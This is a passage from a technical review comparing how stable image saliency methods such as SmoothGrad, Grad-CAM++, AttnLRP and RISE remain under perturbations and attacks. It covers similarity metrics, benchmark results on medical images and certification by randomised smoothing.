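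Dense and sparse maps occur side by side in practice, since Grad-CAM and its relatives produce broad blobs and gradient methods produce fine speckle. When Repetto and colleagues reduced the contrast of skin images, Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 did better than SmoothGrad on ρ (0.90 against 0.62) and on SSIM, but its ℓ2 distance was almost four times as large as SmoothGrad's.

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two maps and ignores their length. In the example with 500 and 20,000 pixels, it sensibly scores the sparse map lower, at 0, than the dense one, at 0.9. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) adopted the related cosine distance because its range does not depend on the number of pixels, so results from different datasets can be compared. According to *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), some early training methods for stabilising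 maps penalised the size of the difference between maps, while later ones used correlation or cosine similarity. However, cosine similarity does not account for distance either. Maps A and B score 0.50, and any larger shift scores 0.

An ℓ2 distance is still useful for following one method, with one scaling, as the perturbation budget grows.

### The largest change nearby

The scores so far compare two maps. Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, looks for the worst case among all images within a distance r of the original:

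maximum sensitivity = max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

This measure usually relies on the ℓ2 distance, so it has the same problems with scale and density. The definition also doesn't require x′ to keep the same class, so a large value may only mean that the model's prediction changed. A method that draws the same map for every image gets a perfect score of 0, as Yeh and colleagues point out.

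The result can depend sharply on r. In the two-pixel example, the model's score is the value of the brighter pixel. The gradient map at (1.00, 0.99) switches from the first pixel to the second once the second becomes brighter, which first happens at a distance of 0.0071. The maximum sensitivity therefore rises from 0 at r = 0.007 to 1.41 at r = 0.008, the largest value possible here.

Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by drawing random images within the radius and keeping the largest change they find. This estimate can be too low but never too high. At r = 0.008, only 2.3% of the permitted images lie beyond the switch, so a test with ten random draws would miss them about four times in five, and the map would appear perfectly stable. A deliberate attacker would move towards the switch instead of sampling at random.

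Researchers also usually average the results from many images, but *Unifying VXAI* notes that they can report the lowest similarity instead. If an attack leaves 95 maps unchanged and completely replaces five, the mean similarity is still 0.95, which is of little use to a radiologist whose patient's map is among the five.

### When random noise looks like an attack

Scores that ignore distance can make harmless noise look dangerous, as Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024). They tested Integrated Gradients maps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Random noise left 54% of the top 100 pixels in place, while the centre-of-mass attack, which searches for a harmful change, left 56%. By this measure, called top-k intersection, noise did slightly more damage than the attack.

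They address this by counting near misses. One version of their score, LENS, treats a top pixel in the original map as kept if the new map has a top pixel within w pixels of it horizontally and vertically. With w = 1, maps A and B score 1.00 instead of 0.50. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures rise to 95% for noise and 94% for the attack, so both had mostly moved the top pixels only a short distance.

The results on ImageNet are less reassuring. These are for Integrated Gradients on SqueezeNet, the network that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked:

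| Change to the image | Top-1,000 intersection | Kept within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 31% | 85% |
| Top-k attack | 5% | 32% |
| Centre-of-mass attack | 9% | 21% |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that saliency maps look fragile because the scores used to compare them are fragile. Their ImageNet figures support this for noise, since most of the apparent damage disappears, but contradict it for attacks, since most of the damage remains.

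Counting near misses can give a meaningless map a high score. If the new map's top 1,000 pixels were spread evenly over a 227 by 227 image, about 95% of all pixels would have one within three pixels, so this grid of dots would score about 0.95 against almost any original. The reverse version of LENS, which checks whether each new top pixel lies near an old one, would give the grid a low score if the original map was concentrated, so a test should report both versions. None of the attacks in the table targeted LENS. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack to target LENS directly, it became weaker, and they concluded that attacking such scores may require different ideas. A good LENS score may therefore partly reflect the lack of a strong attack against it.

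Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, showing them a photograph of a flower with two maps, one from the original image and one from an altered copy, without saying which was which. About 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection. But they counted an answer as agreeing with LENS if the person found the maps similar, found them different but both reasonable, or preferred the altered one. The last two answers come from people who saw a difference. The survey shows that an altered map can look as plausible as the original, which helps an attacker, but it is weak evidence that the maps looked alike. It doesn't show how trained analysts would judge them.

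### When the model's output moves as well

All these scores count any change in the map against the explanation method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the model's output may have changed too. If a small alteration sharply lowers the class score, a map that explains the score should change, and a test that penalizes the method for that change is measuring the classifier's robustness.

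The objection applies to any test that only requires the top class to stay the same, and more strongly to maximum sensitivity, which doesn't require even that. It applies only weakly to the attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues, which barely changed the output.

Kiourti and colleagues propose to compare maps only between images that the model itself scores alike. Their output-similarity-based robustness (OSR) is an average:

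OSR(x) = mean of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, over images x′ with |S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ R

S is the class score before the network converts it into a probability, δ is the largest permitted change in that score, and R limits the change to the image. Lower values of the measure mean more stable maps. The search for suitable images uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the one picture being tested.

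They tested eight methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one good classifier and one poor one. On the X-rays, these had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers. SmoothGrad came second, and Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient were among the less stable, although these two did better on faithfulness. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked the methods differently depending on the classifier. Guided Backpropagation came third on the good X-ray model and last on the poor one, while Integrated Gradients was last on the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the poor one.

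A measure of the method alone should rank methods in a consistent order across classifiers, but a consistent order doesn't prove that a measure reflects only the method. OSR uses the ℓ2 distance, so a method whose maps always contain large numbers could rank badly on every classifier for that reason. Comparing only images with similar scores doesn't remove the model's influence either. The two images in the two-pixel example have the same score, so they count as similar for any δ, yet their gradient maps are opposites.

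The experiments also let the output change more than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high δ, and the images they show use δ = 5. If the other class scores stay the same, a fall of 5 in one class's score can take the model's confidence in that class from 99.3% to 50%, which is the kind of change OSR was meant to exclude.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain tiny images, and the X-rays were the only test images similar to those an analyst works with. Each new image needs its own generative network, which took about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for an X-ray. That is practical for a test set of a few hundred scans but not for a satellite archive. OSR, like the stability measure that Bauer and colleagues used, is an average, so it offers little assurance against an attacker.

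## Which methods held up when attacked

A fair comparison runs the same attack on every explanation method, with the same models, images and perturbation budget. Repetto and colleagues did this for ten methods in a January 2026 paper in *Machine Learning*. They covered more methods and more networks than any attack experiment described so far. They also measured how ordinary image degradation affects the same networks, which helps in judging how strong their attack was.

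### What the test covered

Repetto and colleagues trained eight networks on each of three public medical image collections: photographs of skin lesions (DermaMNIST), cross-sectional scans of the retina (OctMNIST) and chest X-rays of children (PneumoniaMNIST). All images were 224 by 224 pixels. Four of the networks were convolutional (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and the more recent ConvNeXt), and four were vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT). All of them classified between 91% and 95% of the test images correctly.

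Repetto and colleagues tested the convolutional networks with the plain gradient (which they call Saliency), Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM. FinerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that plays down features the predicted class shares with similar classes. Some of these methods have limitations on transformers, so the researchers used two others for those models. AttnLRP extends LRP to the attention layers, which relate patches of the image to each other. LibraGrad changes how gradients pass backwards through a transformer to make older gradient-based methods work better. The researchers combined it with Grad-CAM++, so their LibraGrad maps are a form of Grad-CAM++.

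The attack is a version of the top-k demotion attack that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced. For each image, it repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Compute the map and the class for the current version of the image.
2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the average score of the k pixels that ranked highest in the original map. A small penalty discourages a change of class.
3. Cut back any pixel that has moved by more than ε = 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale.
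4. Keep this version if its average is the lowest so far and the class is still the original one.

This takes a lot of computing, so they attacked only 100 images per method. They required the class to stay the same but let the confidence change.

### SmoothGrad led on average, but not throughout

The table shows the results for four of the methods on convolutional networks. Each cell gives ρ, the score that tolerates very small shifts, followed by structural similarity (SSIM). Both are 1 if the attack changed nothing. The last row gives unweighted averages.

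| Images | Network | SmoothGrad | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet50 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Skin | DenseNet121 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.48 |
| Skin | VGG16 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| Skin | ConvNeXt | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.27 | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.23 |
| Retina | ResNet50 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.52 |
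| Retina | DenseNet121 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Retina | VGG16 | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.50 |
| Retina | ConvNeXt | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| Chest | ResNet50 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.41 |
| Chest | DenseNet121 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.42 |
| Chest | VGG16 | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
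| Chest | ConvNeXt | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| **Average** | | **0.70 / 0.77** | **0.63 / 0.32** | **0.61 / 0.55** | **0.61 / 0.43** |

The corresponding averages for the other four methods are 0.63 / 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, 0.62 / 0.43 for Input × Gradient, 0.51 / 0.47 for Grad-CAM and 0.50 / 0.45 for FinerCAM. Repetto and colleagues place Integrated Gradients among the four weaker methods, although its average ρ equals that of Saliency and is slightly higher than those of DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM++.

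SmoothGrad has the best averages, and they conclude that it is the most robust method on every measure. On ρ, however, it comes first in only 6 of the 12 combinations of network and image collection. Saliency comes first in four, and Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients in one each. The claim is nearly right on SSIM, where SmoothGrad leads in ten combinations, ties with DeepLIFT in one and loses to FinerCAM in one (0.75 against 0.79, for ConvNeXt on chest X-rays).

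Two methods beat SmoothGrad on ρ in individual cases, but these results count less against it because both methods had low SSIM in those cases. On skin images with ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM++ has a ρ of 0.77 against SmoothGrad's 0.60, but its SSIM is 0.23, its lowest in the test. On chest X-rays with DenseNet121, Saliency has a ρ of 0.75 against SmoothGrad's 0.69, but an SSIM of 0.32 against 0.74.

One likely reason for these disagreements is that ρ tends to be higher for maps that spread importance over the whole image. If every pixel in two unrelated maps scores either 1 or 3 at random, ρ between them is about 0.91 even before the blur, because most of the importance lies in the same places. Two unrelated maps that each contain one small bright spot score 0. A gradient map gives almost every pixel some positive score, so part of Saliency's 0.75 may be agreement that any two of its maps would show.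 SSIM has the opposite bias and tends to be higher for maps that are mostly black. Repetto and colleagues did not report each method's score between maps of unrelated images, which would have separated these effects.

Grad-CAM++ results also varied more from image to image than SmoothGrad results. The standard deviation of ρ was between 0.10 and 0.23 for Grad-CAM++ and between 0.02 and 0.12 for SmoothGrad. Some Grad-CAM++ maps therefore probably changed much more than the average.

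The transformer results have a clearer winner:

| Images | Network | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ViT | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.59 |
| Skin | DeiT | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.50 |
| Skin | PiT | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Skin | MedViT | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.28 |
| Retina | ViT | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.59 |
| Retina | DeiT | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.48 |
| Retina | PiT | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.59 |
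| Retina | MedViT | 0.81 / 0.96 | 0.42 / 0.29 |
| Chest | ViT | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| Chest | DeiT | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.35 |
| Chest | PiT | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.37 |
| Chest | MedViT | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.30 / 0.39 |
| **Average** | | **0.82 / 0.85** | **0.62 / 0.44** |

AttnLRP leads in every comparison except ρ for skin images with DeiT. A second table in the paper gives LibraGrad a ρ of 0.50 instead of 0.75 for skin images with PiT, which would widen AttnLRP's lead. AttnLRP's average is higher than SmoothGrad's, but this does not show that it is the better method, because the two were never tested on the same network. Of the four transformers, MedViT, which was built for medical images, had the lowest ρ for LibraGrad in all three collections but the highest SSIM on chest X-rays.

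Repetto and colleagues also raised the budget in steps to 16/255 for SmoothGrad and AttnLRP, and the maps changed more as the budget grew. They plotted no other methods, so their results don't show whether these two keep their lead against stronger attacks.

### Ordinary degradation changes the ranking

An analyst who does not expect a hostile image supplier still has to live with compression, poor contrast and sensor noise. Repetto and colleagues applied simulated versions of all three to the full test sets. These are the ρ scores for skin images, next to those for the attack:

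| Method | Change to the image | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Attack | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | Lower contrast | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | Speckle noise | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Attack | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Lower contrast | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
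| Grad-CAM++ | JPEG compression | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Speckle noise | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Across the three collections, Grad-CAM++ has the highest ρ of the eight methods in 30 of 36 tests, and five of the six exceptions involve ConvNeXt. The same reversal occurs on transformers, where LibraGrad has a higher ρ than AttnLRP in 32 of 36 tests.

The coarse grid behind Grad-CAM++ probably explains why it resists random noise but is vulnerable to attack. Each grid cell depends on a large area of the image, so random errors in individual pixels tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses pixel changes that add up.

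The paper is inconsistent about ordinary degradation. In its conclusion, SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks under both kinds of change, but in its appendix, Grad-CAM++ ranks first for natural noise. The case for SmoothGrad depends heavily on ℓ2 distance, which makes broad blobs look unstable. On the skin images, Grad-CAM++ has better SSIM scores than SmoothGrad on ResNet50 and DenseNet121 for every kind of degradation, but worse scores on ConvNeXt. For someone who uses a map to find a region, ρ is the more relevant score, and Grad-CAM++ does better on it unless the network is ConvNeXt.

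Some of the measured change in the maps may have been justified. Lower contrast hardly affected accuracy on skin images, but JPEG compression and speckle reduced it from over 90% to between 72% and 83%, so the networks were relying on something different in at least some images. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) describes a related case, in which adding watermarks to a lung cancer X-ray shifted the map onto the watermarks, although the classification stayed correct. If the classifier was using the watermarks, as the paper suggests, the new map was accurate.

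### Whether the attack was equally strong against every method

The low scores for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM are solid evidence of weakness at a budget of 2/255, because the attacks changed their maps. The higher scores for SmoothGrad and AttnLRP are only upper limits on how stable those methods are, since a better attack might succeed.

The table for skin images suggests that the attack may have been weak against SmoothGrad. On ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16, it disturbed SmoothGrad maps less than any of the three ordinary degradations did. Across all three collections, measured by ρ, lower contrast damaged SmoothGrad maps more than the attack did in 10 of 12 combinations, while the attack did more damage to Grad-CAM++ maps in 11 of 12. The degradations were not capped at 2/255 as the attack was, so a good attack could still do less damage than they did. But the cap was the same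 for both methods, and the attack was far more effective than lower contrast only against Grad-CAM++.

There are two possible readings. SmoothGrad may really resist deliberate changes, or this attack may have been badly suited to it.

The second reading has a mathematical basis. The attack follows the derivative of the map, the direction in which a small change to the image alters the map fastest. A ReLU network's score is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece. The derivative of a plain gradient map is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attack has no direction to follow. Researchers usually solve this by computing the attack on a copy of the network that uses softplus instead of ReLU, then testing the result on the original. Repetto and colleagues do not describe this step.

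Averaging over noisy copies does not solve this problem for the attacker. In the two-pixel model, whose score is the value of the brighter pixel, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.15 gives the map (0.68, 0.32) at (1.00, 0.90), because the first pixel is brighter in about 68% of the noisy copies. At (0.90, 1.00), the map reverses to (0.32, 0.68) while the score stays at 1.00. But for any fixed set of noisy copies, a tiny change to the image almost never alters which pixel is brighter in any of them, so the map's derivative is zero and an attack that relies on it never leaves the starting point. An adaptive attacker would find the reversal by taking larger steps and comparing the averaged maps.

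Grad-CAM and related methods lack this protection. Their maps are weighted sums of feature maps, which change gradually with the image, so the attack has a usable gradient even in a ReLU network.

The results fit this explanation reasonably well. Of the four convolutional networks, only ConvNeXt uses a smooth activation function (GELU) instead of ReLU. Under attack, Saliency's ρ is between 0.44 and 0.49 on ConvNeXt and between 0.51 and 0.76 on the others. The attack damaged SmoothGrad more than lowering the contrast did in only two combinations, both on ConvNeXt. This isn't proof, since ConvNeXt differs from the older networks in other ways. Saliency maps also changed a good deal on the ReLU networks, but that need not mean the attack was working as intended, because the penalty for changing class still pushes the image in some direction, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that even random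 noise disturbs plain gradient maps.

SmoothGrad is also random, so a second run on the same image will give a different map. With 25 noisy copies in the two-pixel example, the first pixel's score of 0.68 will typically be off by about 0.09 in either direction. Some of the gap between SmoothGrad's 0.70 and a perfect 1 may therefore come from this randomness rather than the attack. Repetto and colleagues do not report the number of noisy copies, the noise level, or whether the noise stayed the same or changed at each step of the attack. They also did not run SmoothGrad twice on unaltered images, which would have shown how much of the change was due to chance. A comparison with random noise of the same size as the attack would also have been useful for all ten methods.

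AttnLRP's scores raise a similar doubt. On retinal scans its SSIM is 0.99 or 1.00 for three of the four transformers, so the attack barely changed the maps. AttnLRP replaces parts of the ordinary backward pass with its own rules. If the software treats some of those rules as constants when it computes the derivative, the attack will miss part of the effect of each pixel change. The paper does not discuss this. Repetto and colleagues have published their code, which is worth checking for these details before anyone relies on the results for SmoothGrad or AttnLRP.

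The attack's objective may also have been too easy to satisfy. As stated in the paper, the objective is to lower the raw scores of the top pixels. The attack can do this by making the whole map fainter, which doesn't change ρ. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this by first scaling each map to a fixed total.

Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence that averages the maps from several methods. In their example, an attack changed a Guided Backpropagation map, but the average of the maps from three other methods changed much less. The attacker had targeted only Guided Backpropagation. An attacker who knew that the analyst looks at an average could target the average.

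On this evidence, SmoothGrad is a reasonable first candidate for a convolutional network whose images an attacker might alter. It has not yet passed a test by an attacker who knows about the smoothing.

### Other comparisons disagree about SmoothGrad

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and the image half of CLIP. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical collections. Their measure of stability is the maximum sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues, the largest change in the map among images within a small distance, and they describe no attack that aims at the map. Lower figures mean more stable maps. These are some of their results for ImageNet:

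| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.477 | 0.336 | 0.351 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.256 | 0.339 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.152 | 0.204 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.299 |
| Occlusion | 0.000 | 0.467 | 0.494 |

Kowsar and colleagues found SmoothGrad to be the least stable of all 11 methods on each model, almost the opposite of what Repetto and colleagues found. The difference between photographs and medical images doesn't fully explain this, because both groups tested ResNet-50 on DermaMNIST and OctMNIST and still disagree about the skin images. They agree about the retinal scans, where Kowsar and colleagues give SmoothGrad 0.102, the plain gradient 0.220 and Grad-CAM 0.743 (lower is better). But on the skin images they give SmoothGrad 0.422, which is worse than the plain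 gradient (0.322) and Grad-CAM (0.385).

SmoothGrad's randomness may be part of the reason. Kowsar and colleagues averaged only 25 noisy copies, and a measure of the largest change includes random differences between runs as well as real instability. But Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad averages no more copies and is among the most stable methods on all three models. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

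The same comparison is one of the few that include occlusion, but its most striking occlusion result is doubtful. It reports a sensitivity of exactly 0.000 on ResNet-50, which would mean that no occlusion map changed at all for any of the 5,000 photographs. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to the fixed pattern in which the covering patch moves, but the pattern is just as fixed on ViT-Base, where the sensitivity is 0.467. An occlusion map records falls in the class score, and those normally change a little whenever the image does. ResNet-50 also has a sensitivity of 0.898 on one collection of abdominal scans (OrganAMNIST). A fault in how the maps were scaled or compared seems more likely than perfect stability.

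Their overall rankings are also a poor guide to stability, because only one of the six measures they combine concerns it. SmoothGrad ranks first overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. The paper and its supplement also give different average ranks for the same test. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, one gives 2.67 and the other 4.50.

Despite these problems, one finding holds up: stability depends on the model as well as the method. IG-IDGI, a version of Integrated Gradients that discards part of each gradient as noise, was the second most stable method on ResNet-50 (0.120) but the second least stable on ViT-Base (0.641). An evaluator who switches from a convolutional network to a transformer therefore needs to retest the chosen method.

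*Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (Nur and Sadat, 2024) tested LIME, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on ImageNet photographs altered by two standard attacks, and compared the maps with outlines of the objects. Classification accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% under one attack and 45.50% under the other, while the match between maps and outlines barely changed. This does not show that the three methods would withstand an attack on the maps, because both attacks aimed only to change the classification. The comparison with outlines also tests only localisation, so a map could move from a bird's head to its tail and match the bird's outline equally well. Nur and Sadat suspect that their measures were not sensitive enough.

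Other evidence on LIME is older and indirect. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites a 2018 study in which methods that perturb the input, such as LIME, gave less consistent explanations after small changes than gradient-based methods did. Galinkin also reports a proof that C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous data, gives the same result as SmoothGrad on average if both use the same noise. The proof doesn't apply to the usual LIME for images, which switches whole regions off instead of adding noise to pixels, so analysts can't assume that LIME is as stable as SmoothGrad.

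None of these comparisons includes RISE, so its lack of a measured weakness is not evidence that it is robust. This gap matters to users of XAITK-Saliency, whose core methods are occlusion and RISE. Researchers rarely attack such methods, perhaps partly because of the computation required. With the 10-pixel patches that Kowsar and colleagues used, one occlusion map of a 224-pixel image takes about 500 runs of the network, so an attack with 100 steps would need about 50,000 runs for a single image. A determined attacker could easily manage that, and could save time by using fewer patches in the early steps.

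### Satellite images, detectors and vision-language models

Repetto, Kowsar, Nur and their colleagues all tested classifiers on medical images or everyday photographs. None tested satellite or radar images, or an object detector, which locates objects as well as naming them, so their rankings are a weak guide for an imagery analyst. A detector produces a separate map for each object it finds, and an attacker could try to shift the map for one truck without changing those for its neighbours, which tests on whole-image classifiers do not cover.

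The speckle results may not carry over to radar. Repetto and colleagues tested networks that had learned from images without added speckle, and adding it greatly reduced their accuracy. ResNet50's accuracy on chest X-rays, for example, fell from 94% to 64%. Speckle is normal in radar images, so a radar classifier learns from speckled images and its maps may react quite differently. The stability tests on radar images by Bauer and colleagues are closer to the analyst's situation, although they used averaged perturbations and not an attack.

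The evidence is slightly better for vision-language models. Babadi and Karimipour's attack changed CLIP's maps, but those maps match patches of the image to a text, so the results do not rank the methods in the tables above. Kowsar and colleagues ranked methods on CLIP, but they removed its text encoder and did not attack the maps. Neither study shows which explanation method an analyst should prefer for a model that answers written questions about an image.

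## Which methods can be certified against small changes

SmoothGrad did best on average against the attack by Repetto and colleagues, but that attack may have been poorly suited to breaking it. Any test that relies on attacks leaves this doubt, because a better attack may still succeed.

Finding the most damaging permitted change to each image would settle the matter. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, consider this probably intractable for most modern classifiers. They compute a certificate instead, which is a proof that some property of the map survives every change up to a given size. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the weights, the explanation method and the smoothing. For any image and any size of change,

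certified similarity ≤ similarity after the worst possible change ≤ similarity after any attack tried so far

A better attack can lower the upper bound on the right, and a better proof can raise the lower bound on the left. If the two bounds are far apart, the map's true stability is unknown.

### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

Anani and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, describe their certificate as the first to cover individual pixels. It uses randomised smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed to protect classifications. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the answer. Anani and colleagues apply the same idea to each pixel's importance:

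1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, with standard deviation σ = 0.15.
2. Compute the saliency map of the noisy copy.
3. Label the K% of pixels with the highest scores "important" and the rest "unimportant".
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are 100 labelled maps.
5. Keep a pixel's label if a statistical test shows, with 99.9% confidence, that it would recur in more than a share τ = 0.75 of all possible noisy copies.
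6. Abstain on every other pixel.

The analyst sees a map with three colours, which mark areas as important, unimportant or without a guarantee. The procedure uses only the finished maps, so it works with any explanation method and does not change the classifier. But the guarantee applies to the three-colour map, not to the original heatmap.

To pass the test in step 5 on its own, a pixel needs the same label in at least 89 of the 100 copies, which is stricter than the threshold itself. If the 99.9% confidence has to cover all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image at once, the simplest correction raises the minimum to 96. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method, because 100 copies are too few to certify a pixel at that threshold even if they all agree. A label with a 95% chance of appearing in each copy has a 0.6% chance of appearing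 in all 100, which is more than the 0.1% error the test allows.

### Where the radius comes from

Suppose that a pixel is "important" in a share p of the noisy copies. The copies form a round cloud centred on the image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud moves with it, and some copies cross into the region where the pixel loses its label. The worst case for the analyst is a flat boundary that lies directly in the attacker's path. Its distance from the original image is then σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move,

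new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The new share stays above one half, which keeps "important" the more common label, as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every certified pixel has a p above τ, so the same radius is safe for all of them:

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.6745 ≈ 0.10

R limits the ℓ2 size of the whole change, not the change to each pixel.

According to the theorem that Anani and colleagues cite, certified labels stay the same within this radius, but the derivation supports only the slightly weaker claim that a label keeps its majority. Its share may still drop below τ, and a fresh run on the altered image would then abstain. An attacker whose changes stay within the radius can therefore remove a pixel's guarantee but cannot turn a certified "important" into a certified "unimportant".

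For example, with K = 50%, the two-pixel model's gradient map marks the brighter pixel "important" and the other "unimportant". The table assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies.

| Image | Copies in which pixel 1 is brighter | Result | Actual distance to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 52% | Abstain on both | 0.007 |
| (1.00, 0.90) | 68% | Abstain on both | 0.07 |
| (1.00, 0.80) | 83% | Certify both | 0.14 |
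| (1.00, 0.60) | 97% | Certify both | 0.28 |

The procedure abstains on images whose result a small change could reverse. In the last two rows, the certified radius of 0.10 is smaller than the true distance because the formula uses the threshold τ instead of the pixel's own share. With only 100 copies, the image at (1.00, 0.80) would usually fail the test too.

### Twelve methods on five networks

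Anani and colleagues certified maps for 100 ImageNet photographs on four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152 and VGG-11) and one transformer (ViT-B/16). The 12 methods were the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion, RISE, and five that weight a layer's feature maps: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad, so it provides no evidence about that method's lead under attack.

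They computed each map both at the input, where a method scores pixels, and at the last spatial layer, where it scores the cells of a coarse grid. They then enlarged the grid to the size of the image.

Their measure of stability is the share of pixels certified as either important or unimportant. A bad method can score well on this measure at low K. If a method's maps were pure noise and K were 10%, each pixel would be unimportant in 90% of the copies, and given enough copies the procedure would certify the entire map as unimportant. With K = 50%, it would certify nothing. The share certified as important is therefore a better guide at low K.

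The measure of localisation is a grid test. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, computes the map for one of the classes, and checks where the important pixels fall:

localisation = certified important pixels in the right photograph / certified important pixels in the whole grid

The score expected by chance is 25%. K also affects the score. At K = 50%, the important pixels cover half the grid and cannot all fit into one quarter of it, so a method that certified all of them could score at most 50%. At K = 10% they would all fit, so some of the improvement that Anani and colleagues found at low K comes from having fewer important pixels to fit.

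A deletion test measures faithfulness. It removes the pixels certified as important, starting with those certified at the lowest K, and records how far the model's confidence in the class falls.

Anani and colleagues present most results as charts, so the table below gives their rough order for ResNet-18.

| Method | Certified at the input | Localisation at the input | Certified at the last layer | Localisation at the last layer |
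|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Most | Near perfect at K = 10% | Many | Good |
| LRP | Second most | Good | More than at the input | Good |
| Occlusion | Few | Good | More than at the input | Good |
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | Almost none | Good, but based on very few pixels | More than at the input | Good |
| Gradient | Almost none | Good, but based on very few pixels | Nearly all | No better than chance |
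| Guided Backpropagation | Almost none | Poor | Nearly all | No better than chance |
| CAM, Grad-CAM and relatives | Few | Worse than chance | Many | Good; near perfect for CAM and Grad-CAM at K = 10% |

In the deletion test at the input, removing the certified pixels in the RISE and LRP maps caused the steepest fall in confidence, and removing those in the Grad-CAM maps caused the smallest. RISE and LRP gave the best balance of the three properties overall.

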